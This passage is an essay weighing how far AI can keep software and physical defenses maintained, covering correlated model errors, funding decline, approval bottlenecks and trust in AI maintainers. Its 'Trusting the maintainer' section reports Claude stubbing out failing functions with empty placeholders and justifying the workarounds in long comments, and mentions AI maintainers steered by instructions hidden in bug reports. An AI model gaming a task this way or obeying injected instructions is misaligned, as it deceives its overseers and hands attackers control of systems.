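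### One model everywhere

Human maintainers make different mistakes from one another, which is wasteful but gives some protection. If most organizations use the same model, they may all have the same blind spot. In the Bun project, copies of Claude both wrote the code and reviewed it. If a reviewer misses 10 of every 100 flaws, a second reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would miss about one of those 10, while a copy of the first might miss eight.

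Buying from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question has four options, they would agree by chance a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

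Repairs can spread a failure too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them in hospitals and airports, because they all took updates from the same supplier. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage, but leaves the last group exposed to whatever the update was meant to fix while it waits.

A shared model can also become unavailable. Gergely mentions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls took away access to the model behind the Bun project for a time. A hospital that had let its security staff go and relied on that model would have had to wait until it was available again. As a backup, the hospital could keep a model that runs on its own computers, even a weaker one, and test occasionally that it works.

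### Who pays and who approves

Even if AI makes defense cheap, governments still have to fund it. Suppose AI cuts the cost of protection by 90% and the government at first keeps its old budget, which is now ten times what it needs. If spending then halves every five years, it falls below what is needed after 5 × log₂ 10 years, or about 17. The surplus usefully delays underfunding but doesn't prevent it, and the delay disappears if the finance ministry takes the 90% saving immediately.

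The protection lasts indefinitely only if its cost keeps falling at least as fast as the budget. That could happen for software, where the price of AI work has been dropping quickly. But attackers benefit from the same price drop, so defenders need more protection.

Someone must also approve the changes. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes an AI agent that updates code across thousands of the company's projects, and the bottleneck created by so many changes needing approval. Companies can automatically approve low-risk changes that are easy to undo. Power plants can't do this as freely, because a bad change could stop production or damage equipment. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can refuse a patch for any reason, and the owner of an old router may never hear that a patch exists.

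### Trusting the maintainer

Anyone who can repair a system can also sabotage it. In 2024 an engineer at Microsoft noticed that logins on a test computer were taking half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small component of many Linux systems. A volunteer had put it there after spending more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. An AI that maintains millions of computers would have far more power than that volunteer. It might have goals that its developers didn't intend, or an attacker might steer it with instructions hidden in a bug report.

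An AI maintainer can also cut corners without hostile intent. When Sumner asked Claude to get Bun's code to compile, it got rid of errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty placeholders. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner caught this because he was reading the output. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within hours.

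An AI that does the maintenance also needs maintenance. DARPA's contest ran for about six days, and the systems that came second and third both stopped working partway through. The winner earned much of its lead just by continuing to run. Nobody was allowed to intervene during the contest, whereas a company could restart a failed system if somebody noticed the failure.

These problems have partial answers. A company can give one AI the right to propose changes and another the right to approve them, limit what each can reach, and keep records that neither can alter. Where code can be proved correct, it doesn't matter whether its author is trustworthy. But each safeguard is another defense that somebody must maintain. If a few companies run the AI that repairs everyone's software, they will have much of the central control that Buterin wanted a defended world to avoid.

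### Filters, vaccines and people

AI helps much less with maintaining physical defenses. In a school, it could use air-sensor readings to detect a clogged filter and order a new one, but a factory would still have to make the filter and someone would have to install it. Suppose a city spends 30% of its wastewater-monitoring budget on analyzing data and writing reports, and 70% on collecting samples, laboratory supplies and staff. Even if AI did all the analysis and reporting for free, the program would still need 70% of its original budget. If the city cut that budget in half, it would have to close more than a quarter of the program. Robots may eventually do more of the physical work, but they would need maintenance too.

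Vaccination also needs consent. AI could remind parents about appointments and spot communities where coverage is falling, which would help families who have merely fallen behind. It might also reduce distrust. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But those people had agreed to take part in a study, and a parent who distrusts the health department may not want to talk to its chatbot.

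Responding to an emergency requires trained people on hand. An AI could coach an inexperienced technician through making a vaccine, which might partly make up for the lack of practice during ten idle years, but it couldn't replace a missing technician or a rusted machine.

### What is left of the pessimistic argument

In software, AI most weakens the step in the argument from falling effort to inadequate protection. A smaller budget can buy the same security as long as costs fall fast enough to offset both the shrinking budget and improving attackers. AI also weakens the premise that gaps stay hidden. A company that uses it to attack its own network every night should find decay within days, though someone still has to act on the results. Better programming languages and formal proofs reduce decay itself, but mostly in programs that someone has chosen to rebuild.

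AI does little to weaken the premise that success removes the visible reason to pay for upkeep, and may strengthen it, since people notice a defense even less when no one they know works on it. Effort would still rise and fall with fear wherever people decide whether to fund the AI, approve its repairs or check its work. An attack could also still be too severe to learn from, and a failure shared by every system that relies on one model would make such an attack worse. For filters, laboratories and vaccination, nearly the whole argument still holds, because AI can't yet do most of the work that people stop doing there.
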